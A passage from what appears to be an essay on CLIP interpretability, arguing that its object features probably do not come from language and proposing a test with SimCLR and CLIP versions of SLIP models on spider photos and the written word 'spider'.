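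CLIP's features for ordinary kinds of objects therefore probably don't come from language. This conclusion doesn't extend to its features for names, emotions or holidays, because Mahner and colleagues used photographs of physical objects, which hardly test for them. Language is a more plausible source where the things a neuron responds to don't look alike, as with skulls and tombstones, or a spider and the word "spider". One could test this directly by showing the SimCLR and CLIP versions of the SLIP models photographs of spiders and pictures of the word, and counting the neurons in each that respond to both. If the SimCLR versions had as many of these neurons as the CLIP versions, captions couldn't be the reason for them.
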